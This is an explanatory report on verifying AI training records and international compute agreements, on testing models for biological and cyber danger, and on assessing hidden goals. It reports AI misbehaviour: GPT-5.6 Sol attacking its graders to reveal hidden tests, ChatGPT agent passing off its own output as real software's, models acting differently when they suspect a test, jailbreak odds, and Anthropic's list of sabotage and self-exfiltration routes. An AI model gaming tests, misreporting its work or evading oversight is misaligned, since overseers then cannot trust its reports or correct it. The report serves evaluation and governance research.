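Computers round numbers, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits may have to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, each small number is lost to rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary with the hardware and software, or from one run to the next. The differences are tiny, but each training step builds on the one before, so two runs of the same training gradually diverge even when nobody has cheated.

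An inspector therefore can't simply compare the hash of the rerun's final weights with the sealed one, since the smallest difference would change it completely. Choi and colleagues compare distances between weights instead. If W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of a segment, W₁ the recorded one at the end, and Ŵ the result of the rerun, the segment passes if

‖Ŵ − W₁‖ / [½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)] < ε

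The gap between the two end points must be small compared with how far the weights moved during the segment. The inspector can set the tolerance ε by repeating an honest segment several times and measuring the spread. Developers could instead force every machine to calculate identically, but according to *OVIG* (2026), a paper on verifying AI training, this can raise costs or change the normal training environment. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the developer gives the auditor extra information to remove the effect of the hardware.

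A tolerance also leaves room for cheating. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect very small changes to the weights, which a developer could use to plant a backdoor.

### Making a false record hard to invent

Rerunning the training can confirm that the recorded data lead from one checkpoint to the next, but a forger can search for substitute batches that produce nearly the same checkpoint, as Thudi and colleagues did.

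Choi and colleagues prevent a forger from searching for a convenient batch for each training step. The developer hashes every document, combines the hashes with a small random number, and hashes the result to get a "seed". The seed determines both the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the documents. Replacing even one document changes the seed, which changes the whole order.

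They also found a test that takes little enough computing for an inspector to run on every segment. Just after a model trains on a passage, it predicts that passage unusually well, but this effect fades with further training. The inspector samples the passages listed for a segment and checks whether the model's predictions of them improved most at the checkpoint right after that segment. With 1% of the data, this test and the check on document order together take about 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

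They tried to fool these tests with a version of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, saving 18 checkpoints. In one attack, they spliced two runs together to hide the early data. The weights jumped at the join, and the later model showed no memory of the earlier documents. In another, they made up the intermediate checkpoints by averaging, and these failed the memory test. The memory test also detected training segments in which the developer had skipped some of the listed data.

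Undeclared extra data were harder to find. The memory test missed them because the inspector doesn't know which passages to try. Rerunning the segment exposed them, even when the extra material was computer code that made up only 5% of the segment's data. The inspector could choose which segments to rerun by looking for unusually large changes in the weights. However, the method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, so it can't rule out a backdoor planted that way.

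Choi and colleagues describe their tests as an opening proposal and don't claim they are provably secure. The tests also don't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it based on a grader's rewards. The model generates its own training data, so the developer can't fix the data's order by hashing it in advance. The developer could still record each attempt and seal the record afterwards, but would lose the main defence against forgery. This is a serious gap because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning for frontier models.

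Later work has produced some tools, but nothing close to a system for frontier training. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype that hashes and signs the records of a training job so anyone can detect later tampering. The prototype handles only fairly simple tasks on images and tables, and the verifier has to trust the platform where the records are signed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility survey, rates checking training records from sampled chips as still needing research and development.

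### Finding runs that nobody declared

A developer could pass all these checks on one training run and carry out a second in secret. Shavit's proposal therefore starts with the hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and few factories can make the chips.

In his design, each chip's built-in software pauses at random moments, copies the part of the model in the chip's memory to the owner's storage, and keeps a hash of it. Inspectors later check a random sample of chips for tampering and read their hashes. The owner must produce a training record that explains each hash. Refusing to do so counts as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

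The number of chips to inspect depends on how large a run the inspectors want to catch. Shavit's figures below assume one snapshot per chip every ten days on average and a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end.

| Computing operations in the run | Inspections a year if the owner has 100,000 chips | Inspections a year for 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3, released in 2020) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
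| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

Large runs are easier to catch because they leave traces on more chips. The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the listed size, since a snapshot can't show a violation until the run has passed the limit. Faster chips make runs harder to catch because each run needs fewer of them. Shavit estimates that if there were 10 million chips three times as fast as those in the table, catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world would take 232,000 inspections a year and about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

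The staffing is therefore realistic, but Shavit's scheme also depends on snapshot features that no chip yet has. For that reason, *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, credits the scheme as its main inspiration but largely sets it aside.

### Rivals who agree to limit training

Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size without first passing safety tests. Each might gain by cheating, and neither would accept the other's word. Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but five years of serious effort would probably make verification possible.

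Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the sealed records. One uses security features that some leading AI chips already have, which let a chip prove what program it ran without revealing the data. The other puts inspected devices on the network connections between machines to hash all the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches such a device. With either method, the two countries would open the records in a neutral data centre that they built and secured together. Harack and colleagues think external devices might take as little as several months of focused work, while new chip features would take years to spread.

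Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification:

1. security features built into the chips
2. taps on the network between chips
3. sensors that measure quantities such as power use
4. programmes for whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
6. ordinary intelligence gathering

Any one layer, fully built, could in principle verify compliance. Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent", so a state that cheats would have to defeat them all. This claim deserves the same suspicion as the claim that separately written flight software fails independently. A government that can hide a data centre from foreign satellites can probably also frighten its engineers into silence. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

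The layers that rely on people need little new technology. A secret project on this scale would employ many people, and any of them might reveal it. But the value of these layers depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Harack and colleagues would use interviews and whistleblowers to support other evidence, and they warn that a state could keep witnesses away from inspectors or staff the project only with people it trusts.

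Inspectors would also have to visit the data centres to confirm that the chips and wiring are as declared. Harack and colleagues expect little objection to these visits, because someone walking past the racks sees mostly equipment and cables. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles entered far more sensitive places. Millions of AI chips are in use, too many to keep re-examining, so inspectors would check each site thoroughly once, then rely on continuous monitoring and spot checks.

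States resist inspection when it reveals more than the agreement requires. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services against him. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because checking laboratories could expose trade secrets. An army may likewise not want a rival to know where its AI chips are. Sealed records reduce this problem because a rival can learn that a training run obeyed the rules without seeing the model. Both sides still have to trust the machines that open the records and the tests those machines run.

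The hardest claim to verify is that a country did not train a forbidden model. A country can prove it has a model by demonstrating it, but it has no comparable way to prove that it never trained one. The best available method is to account for all the country's computing power. If inspectors know how many chips the country has, and its declared work would have used nearly all the computing those chips could do, little capacity remains for undeclared training.

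However, even a small gap in the accounting could hide large training runs. A data centre with 100,000 chips provides 10 million chip-days of computing in 100 days. If inspectors can account for 95% of that, 500,000 chip-days remain unexplained. By Shavit's figures, a training run of about 10²⁵ operations takes 115,000 days on one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, at full theoretical speed. The unexplained 5% could hide four such runs. This method also doesn't cover data centres that inspectors don't know exist, so states would have to track chips from the factory and use their own intelligence gathering to look for hidden sites.

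### Talks between Washington and Beijing

No such agreement existed in late 2026. At a summit in Washington that September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the talks would take place by November. "Superintelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's account also included a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

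US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

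These accounts describe no limit on training and no inspections. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two governments to set up, at most, a system for reporting incidents. Even that would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. An incident channel is useful, but it works only if the country where the incident happened chooses to report it.

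Some American politicians want to go much further. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Congress could use American inspectors to enforce a pause on American companies, but a pause that also bound China would need the kind of verification that Harack and Baker describe. Trump has said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

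The United States also continues to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Baker and colleagues suggest that if it could verify how a buyer uses the chips, it might block military uses without banning sales to a whole country. That would give both governments a practical reason to develop verification, even if neither wants to limit its own training.

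### What a true record leaves open

The linking assumption for sealed records is that they cover all the training that matters. Shavit acknowledges that companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features and some in places that governments can't trace. Some chips would also need exemptions, because the same hardware runs climate models and nobody can reliably distinguish that work from AI training. The guarantee then applies only to the chips that the owner lets inspectors monitor. Small training runs are not covered at all, including further training of a model that someone else built.

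A check may also come too late. Under Shavit's schedule, inspectors may find a forbidden run up to 30 days after it ends. By then the developer may have used the model, or someone may have copied the weights to hardware that no inspector monitors. Inspectors might catch a run before it finishes if they set the detection threshold at a fraction of the legal limit and sample continuously, but this requires more inspections because smaller runs leave fewer traces. The sealed record is still useful for assigning blame, and the prospect of discovery may deter a developer that would suffer heavily from being caught. Neither prevents an accident that the developer didn't foresee. Hashes can also protect a laboratory's internal logs from later alteration, but someone still has to read the logs in time.

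Finally, a model can be dangerous even if its training record is complete and true. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying a limit on computing, or a score on a risk test, does not show whether the limit or the test addresses the danger. An inspector might confirm that a developer trained a model on exactly the documents it listed, and that none of them were on its list of hazardous biology papers. The model may still have worked out some of the missing facts from the remaining documents, or learned to follow instructions only when there are signs that someone is watching. Nobody can yet tell from a training record what a model learned.

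## Dangerous abilities: the decisions to assume what could not be ruled out

Developers can test what a model does even when they cannot tell from its training record what it learned. But nobody can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon by giving one group of people the model and another only the internet, then seeing which group makes a weapon. Developers instead run safer experiments and judge how much they can infer from the results about the real danger. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have several times added safeguards to a model because they could not show that it was harmless.

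### From exam questions to laboratory work

Developers try to measure "uplift", which is how much more people can do with a model than without it. They use four main kinds of test, listed from cheapest to most realistic.

| Test | What happens | Linking assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | The model answers questions about virology or laboratory methods, and graders compare it with experts | Missing knowledge is what holds novices back, and the model can pass it on in a form they can use |
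| Expert red-teaming | Specialists play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model | Specialists can judge what would help a novice, and find in days what an attacker might find in months |
| Planning exercises | Volunteers write a plan for making a weapon, with or without the model | People who write better plans would also carry them out better |
| Harmless laboratory tasks | Volunteers do real experiments with safe materials, with or without the model | Skill with safe materials carries over to dangerous ones, and volunteers try as hard as an attacker would |

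Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published results from the first three kinds in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report that accompanied the model's release in May 2025. One knowledge test had 33 questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic had set the threshold for concern at 27 answers that matched or beat an expert's. Claude Opus 4 gave 17, slightly fewer than earlier Claude models. This suggested that the model was well short of danger, although Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Another knowledge test, on virology and with images, had become too easy to be informative, because even the previous Claude model had beaten the experts' average of 22.1%.

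Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte then spent three days trying to get dangerous help from the model. They found that it substantially increased risk in some parts of the process but also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

In the planning exercise, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of up to 2.8 times was acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk.

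These thresholds are hard to defend. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect plan would have scored only four times as much, and no model could have reached the fivefold threshold. The groups were also very small. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 percentage points on both scores, which means the uplift could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3 times if we combine the ends of those margins. Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world. Ho and Berg, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, asked whether such tests measure the risk from amateurs at all.

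### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence so far comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest public trial of AI help with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests and answers.

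Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks imitated "reverse genetics", building a virus from its known genetic sequence. In the core series of tasks, participants had to keep human cells alive through three rounds of growth, assemble two rings of DNA from fragments, and use cells to produce adeno-associated virus, which researchers use in gene therapy. Participants received a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials that included irrelevant ones, but no instructions. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

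Four of the 77 people with AI help completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, although this difference could have been chance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimate that AI help made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At the low end, AI help would have made people less likely to succeed.

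The models were most useful for step-by-step procedures. They often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that novices would have had trouble noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

These findings weaken the case for treating a high exam score as a sign of danger. Leading models had already outscored experts on questions about laboratory work, but they gave novices at most modest help in a laboratory.

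### Why the trial does not clear later models

The trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate, even for the models it tested. When planning it, Hong and colleagues had assumed that 19% of people would complete the core sequence without AI and 40% with it. To detect a rise from p₀ to p₁, each group needs roughly

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

people, where the two constants again set the confidence at 95% and the chance of detecting a real effect at 80%. A rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 250 people per group, more than three times as many as took part. A fivefold rise, to 33%, would take only about 25. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold gain and weak evidence against a doubling.

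The result is even weaker evidence about later models. The last session was in August 2025 and the results appeared the following February, by which time developers had released newer models. Wrong DNA sequences caused a large part of the AI group's difficulty, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology models had since greatly reduced such errors. People are also getting better at using AI. The result is therefore a lower bound on the help a model can give.

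The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or join the tasks into one project. But they could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only about 156 hours, while a determined attacker could take years. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

A new trial for every model would be slow and expensive, and the model would probably be on the market or out of date before the results arrived. Developers therefore have to make decisions without trial results.

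### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, defined a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached the threshold needed the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it explained that a model also needed them if the company had not yet shown it to be sufficiently far below the threshold, so an inconclusive test was enough to require ASL-3.

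The results for Claude Opus 4 were inconclusive. Its 2.53-fold uplift was within the acceptable range but close to the limit. On two long computer-based tasks about acquiring and designing a virus, it scored 83% and 72%. Anthropic had decided that it could rule out danger if a score was below 50% and should assume danger if a score was above 80%. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed the protections and was applying them as a precaution. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic gave the same reason in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

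The tests still influenced the decision. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released at the same time, gave an uplift of 1.70 times in the planning exercise and did less well with the Deloitte specialists. Anthropic concluded it could rule out the danger for that model and released it with ordinary protections.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run programs. The company's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but applied the rating and the associated safeguards anyway.

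The evidence was mixed here too. The model scored below the typical expert's 42% when asked to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. It answered four of ten very hard questions that mostly required searching the literature, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. In a computer test, it designed DNA fragments almost perfectly, a task with which models had often failed to help the novices in Boston. But when it could not run a piece of design software, it wrote its own substitute and passed off the output as the original software's. Seven outside experts thought the model could greatly help people with laboratory experience, though its mistakes might set a semi-experienced person back by months.

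OpenAI argued that each new model had been only a little better than the last, and that a series of small steps can cross a threshold without any one of them looking important. This is a good reason not to compare a model only with its predecessor. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote in a social media post, quoted by Fortune (2025), that releasing the model without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the company couldn't say for sure that it was dangerous. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating for the same reason.

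### GPT-6 Astra: a suspicion confirmed

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had a "Critical" cyberattack ability. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached this view the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and said outside organisations would test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards.

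The answer came 25 days later in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also found a way to get from an ordinary user's account on a hardened operating system to full control of the machine.

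OpenAI could settle this question quickly because attacks on software can be tested almost directly. Testers can let a model attack a real browser on a computer they own, then report the flaws to the browser's maintainers. A successful attack establishes a lower bound on the model's ability, which is all that a "Critical" rating needs. The rating still involves some judgement, because the definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's main examples are one browser and one operating system.

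OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and restricted its strongest hacking abilities to selected testers. In this case the precaution turned out to be right. Nobody can find out in a comparable way whether the precautions over biology were necessary, because the equivalent demonstration would be a working weapon.

### The opposite call on novel weapons

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A "CB-1" model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A "CB-2" model could do the job of the rare experts whose skills are the main obstacle to developing a new weapon.

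Anthropic thinks its leading models have CB-1 abilities but has so far judged that they fall short of CB-2. In June 2026, it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" for Claude Mythos 5, and thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In September, it judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

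The evidence consists of tests run by people and automated tests that stand in for weapons research. One automated test requires the AI to model and design RNA sequences, and another requires it to predict whether altered shells of adeno-associated virus will still package their contents. In an outside review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR pointed out that the judgement depends heavily on tests that need a lot of expert labour. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic last added an automated test for CB-2 in May.

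This is an inability argument. Its linking assumption is that a model which can't replace a top expert on these harmless problems couldn't replace one on a weapon either. The assumption is plausible, but it is hard to say what score would show that a model had replaced an expert. Anthropic had this difficulty in 2025 with "creative biology" questions from the organisation SecureBio, whose researchers expected human experts to score about 10%. Claude Opus 4 averaged 45%, and 81% if graders counted the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic nevertheless treated the result as weak evidence that the model was *not* close to the higher danger level, because earlier models had scored about the same and it was unclear where the passing mark should be.

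The standard of proof has also changed. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic acted because it could not rule out the danger. *Section 2*, a summary of the tests on Anthropic's later model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the 2026 version of the policy puts less weight on ruling abilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Under the earlier approach, "some uncertainty" might have been enough to trigger the next level of protection.

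The verdict on CB-2 is less reassuring than it sounds, but Anthropic did not rely on it alone and took extra precautions. When it released Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for the general public, it said its existing safeguards were no longer sufficient given its concern about well-resourced attackers, as HLTH (2026) reported. It therefore sent many questions about biology and chemistry to an older model.

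### A measure that broke down

An inability argument needs a test that still works on very capable models. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, had trouble meeting this requirement when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it would take a skilled person, and most of the tasks are in programming. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports over 100 tasks, ranging from a few minutes to a day of human work.

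GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted work containing an attack on the grading system that revealed the hidden tests it had to pass. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways.

| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
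|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and more data of the same kind wouldn't settle which is right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may make the model look weaker than it is, since it might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with a long project it never did. Leaving such attempts out removes several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative. The cheating is also evidence of an ability, since a model that can break into its own grading system is good at finding weaknesses in software.

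METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement, so it relied on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI progress. From these it concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be correct, but METR could not confirm it with its own measurement. OpenAI also had a legal right to review the post before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but warns that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

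Biology tests have the same weakness. Anthropic found that Claude models could score very highly on some computational biology tasks by looking up or remembering published results, so the scores overstated the models' ability to reason through many steps, which the tasks were supposed to test.

### Testing the safeguards instead

A developer that assumes its model is dangerous has to show that its safeguards would stop an attacker, but no longer has to prove whether the model is dangerous. Safeguards are usually easier to investigate, because a tester can try to get past them without making anything dangerous, and can do so as often as time and money allow. The developer can then repair any weaknesses the tester finds.

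For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used classifiers that monitor conversations in real time and block help with biological weapons. They are meant mainly to stop "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that reliably bypass a model's restrictions. Someone making a weapon would need help with many steps over a long period, so a trick that works once is of limited use. The classifiers are not meant to block every fact, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, monitored conversations afterwards, and planned to fix serious weaknesses within days or weeks.

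As with other safety tests, clean results don't prove that a safeguard will hold. Outside testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks in Anthropic's system, and the company says it could fix them. In September 2026 Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak in Claude Fable 5.1, but how much that finding means depends on how hard people had looked for one.

A high refusal rate can also make a model seem more resistant to repeated attempts than it is. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI adds classifiers and closer monitoring of risky accounts. Much of the protection has to come from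 these extra layers, because they can stop someone who keeps trying.

The linking assumption is that attackers will use the protected version. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers, so Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include more than 100 security measures. One limits how fast data can leave its systems. Because the weights are very large, copying them would take a long time or cause a noticeable burst of traffic. But Anthropic designed these protections mainly against criminals and other non-government groups, and outsiders can't easily check them. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's system card, calls a claim to meet OpenAI's security standard "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

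Precaution also only postpones the need to measure a model's abilities. Once a developer assumes that its model has reached one danger level, it has to decide whether the model has reached the next, because safeguards that are good enough against a novice may not stop a state laboratory. Anthropic had to rule out the level above ASL-3 before it could release Claude Opus 4, and its uncertainty over CB-2 is the same problem with stronger models.

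### The cost to legitimate users

Safeguards inevitably block some legitimate work. Biologists and chemists using Fable 5 often received answers from an older model instead. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks might interrupt defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to security. If a model was never dangerous, its safeguards disrupted this work without preventing any harm.

Developers have answered by giving trusted users more freedom. Anthropic offers exemptions to vetted organisations and sells approved customers Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser restrictions. It also says that Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, though still more than its model Opus 5. The exemptions and approvals help large, well-known institutions most. A small laboratory with no relationship with Anthropic may find it harder to qualify, even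 if its work is just as valuable.

Even a small chance that the model would enable someone to build a weapon that could kill thousands of people justifies considerable inconvenience. But the same argument could justify almost any restriction, so it needs a limit. Ability tests can provide one, as they did for Claude Sonnet 4. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence. That praise is deserved as long as OpenAI keeps looking for the evidence and would relax the safeguards if it found they were unnecessary. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might relax Claude Opus 4's safeguards if it reached that conclusion.

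### Thresholds that move

A developer that writes its own thresholds can change them when a model gets close. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' published terms, describes such a change. The CB-2 threshold in Anthropic's policy had covered models that could help "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under a change in version 3.3 that Anthropic calls a clarification, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

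The record cites the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic published on 28 May 2026. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but said it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model like that might well have met the earlier description. The new wording seems harder for a model to meet, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, but this does not show that it changed the wording to suit its next release.

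Developers have good reasons to revise thresholds. They wrote the early ones before they had much experience of testing, and some were plainly faulty, such as the fivefold uplift threshold that no model could have reached. A more precise definition may also be easier to test. The objection is strongest when a company changes the definition shortly before applying it to a stronger model. A developer could answer much of it by having outsiders review the change and by publishing its own assessment of the next model under both the old and new definitions.

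## Hidden goals: the assessments of Claude Mythos Preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro

A developer can measure whether a model is able to sabotage research or copy itself to an outside computer. Whether the model would try is a separate question, which matters more as models become more capable. In the worst case, which researchers call "scheming", a model covertly pursues a goal that its developer doesn't share. Two companies have published detailed arguments that particular models posed little risk of this kind. Anthropic argued mainly that Claude Mythos Preview had no such goals, while Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not hide such goals well enough to cause severe harm.

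### Why good behaviour isn't enough

A model with harmful goals may behave well in tests because its developer would probably retrain or withhold it after seeing it misbehave. A model without harmful goals would also behave well, so an evaluator can't tell from a good result which kind of model is being tested. If a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the tests would catch one in 20 models concealing such a goal, a clean result should lower the developer's estimate only to about 4.8%.

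Evaluators can try to rule out hidden goals by watching the model when it has no reason to suspect a test, examining the computations inside it, or showing that it lacks the skill to keep such goals hidden. Anthropic used all three methods, while Google DeepMind relied on the last.

### Models that recognise a test

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, reported on an experimental OpenAI training run. The share of test cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation rose from 2% early in the run to 20.6% by the end. They also found that models acted covertly less often when their reasoning mentioned a test, which is evidence that this awareness changes behaviour. Training OpenAI's o3 model against covert behaviour had cut the rate from 13% to 0.4%, but this may be partly because the model recognised tests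 more often.

The problem had grown by 2026. When Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, it saw no flagrant misbehaviour. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's goals without substantial further experiments. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also mentions rising evaluation awareness as a limit on its tests for research sabotage.

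A model can suspect that it is being tested without writing so, and counting written remarks misses these cases. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity suggested this happened with Mythos Preview in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing. This figure and OpenAI's 20.6% come from different models and methods, so they don't show a trend.

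Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes Gemini models that correctly identified a scenario as fictional and then played the part of a misaligned AI. A commenter on the original post noted that sabotage fell when the testers removed phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" from the instructions. Bad behaviour in an artificial test is therefore weaker evidence of a harmful goal than it first appears, although a model that behaves badly when a situation seems fictional could mistake a real situation for fiction.

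### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) appeared on 7 April, when the company gave a limited set of customers access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's own staff were already using the model heavily, often with little supervision. The update considers six ways in which the model could use that access to make a later catastrophe more likely:

1. doing safety research badly on purpose, a little at a time
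2. sabotaging a few important safety experiments
3. planting backdoors in code for future models to use
4. corrupting the training data of future models
5. copying itself to computers outside the company
6. running a hidden copy of itself inside the company

Any of these six would cause harm only if the model attempted it and succeeded. Anthropic assesses the attempt and its success separately. It has "moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview would not attempt any of the six, which is less confidence than it had in earlier models. It rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

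Anthropic also calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date, meaning the model's behaviour came closest to what the company intended. The two judgements are compatible because people give a more capable model harder work and watch it less closely, so its rare failures can do more damage.

The update gives no probability for "very low". In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the summary of its report on the successor model, Mythos 5, because the alignment risk was "low" in the summary but "very low" in a later section. Without numbers, a reader can't tell how large that correction was.

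Anthropic looked for harmful goals in Claude Mythos Preview and found none. Anthropic says this could mean that the model has none, that it concealed them, or that the assessment never created the conditions in which they appear. It considers the first explanation much more likely, and to support that view it needs evidence that makes the other two implausible.

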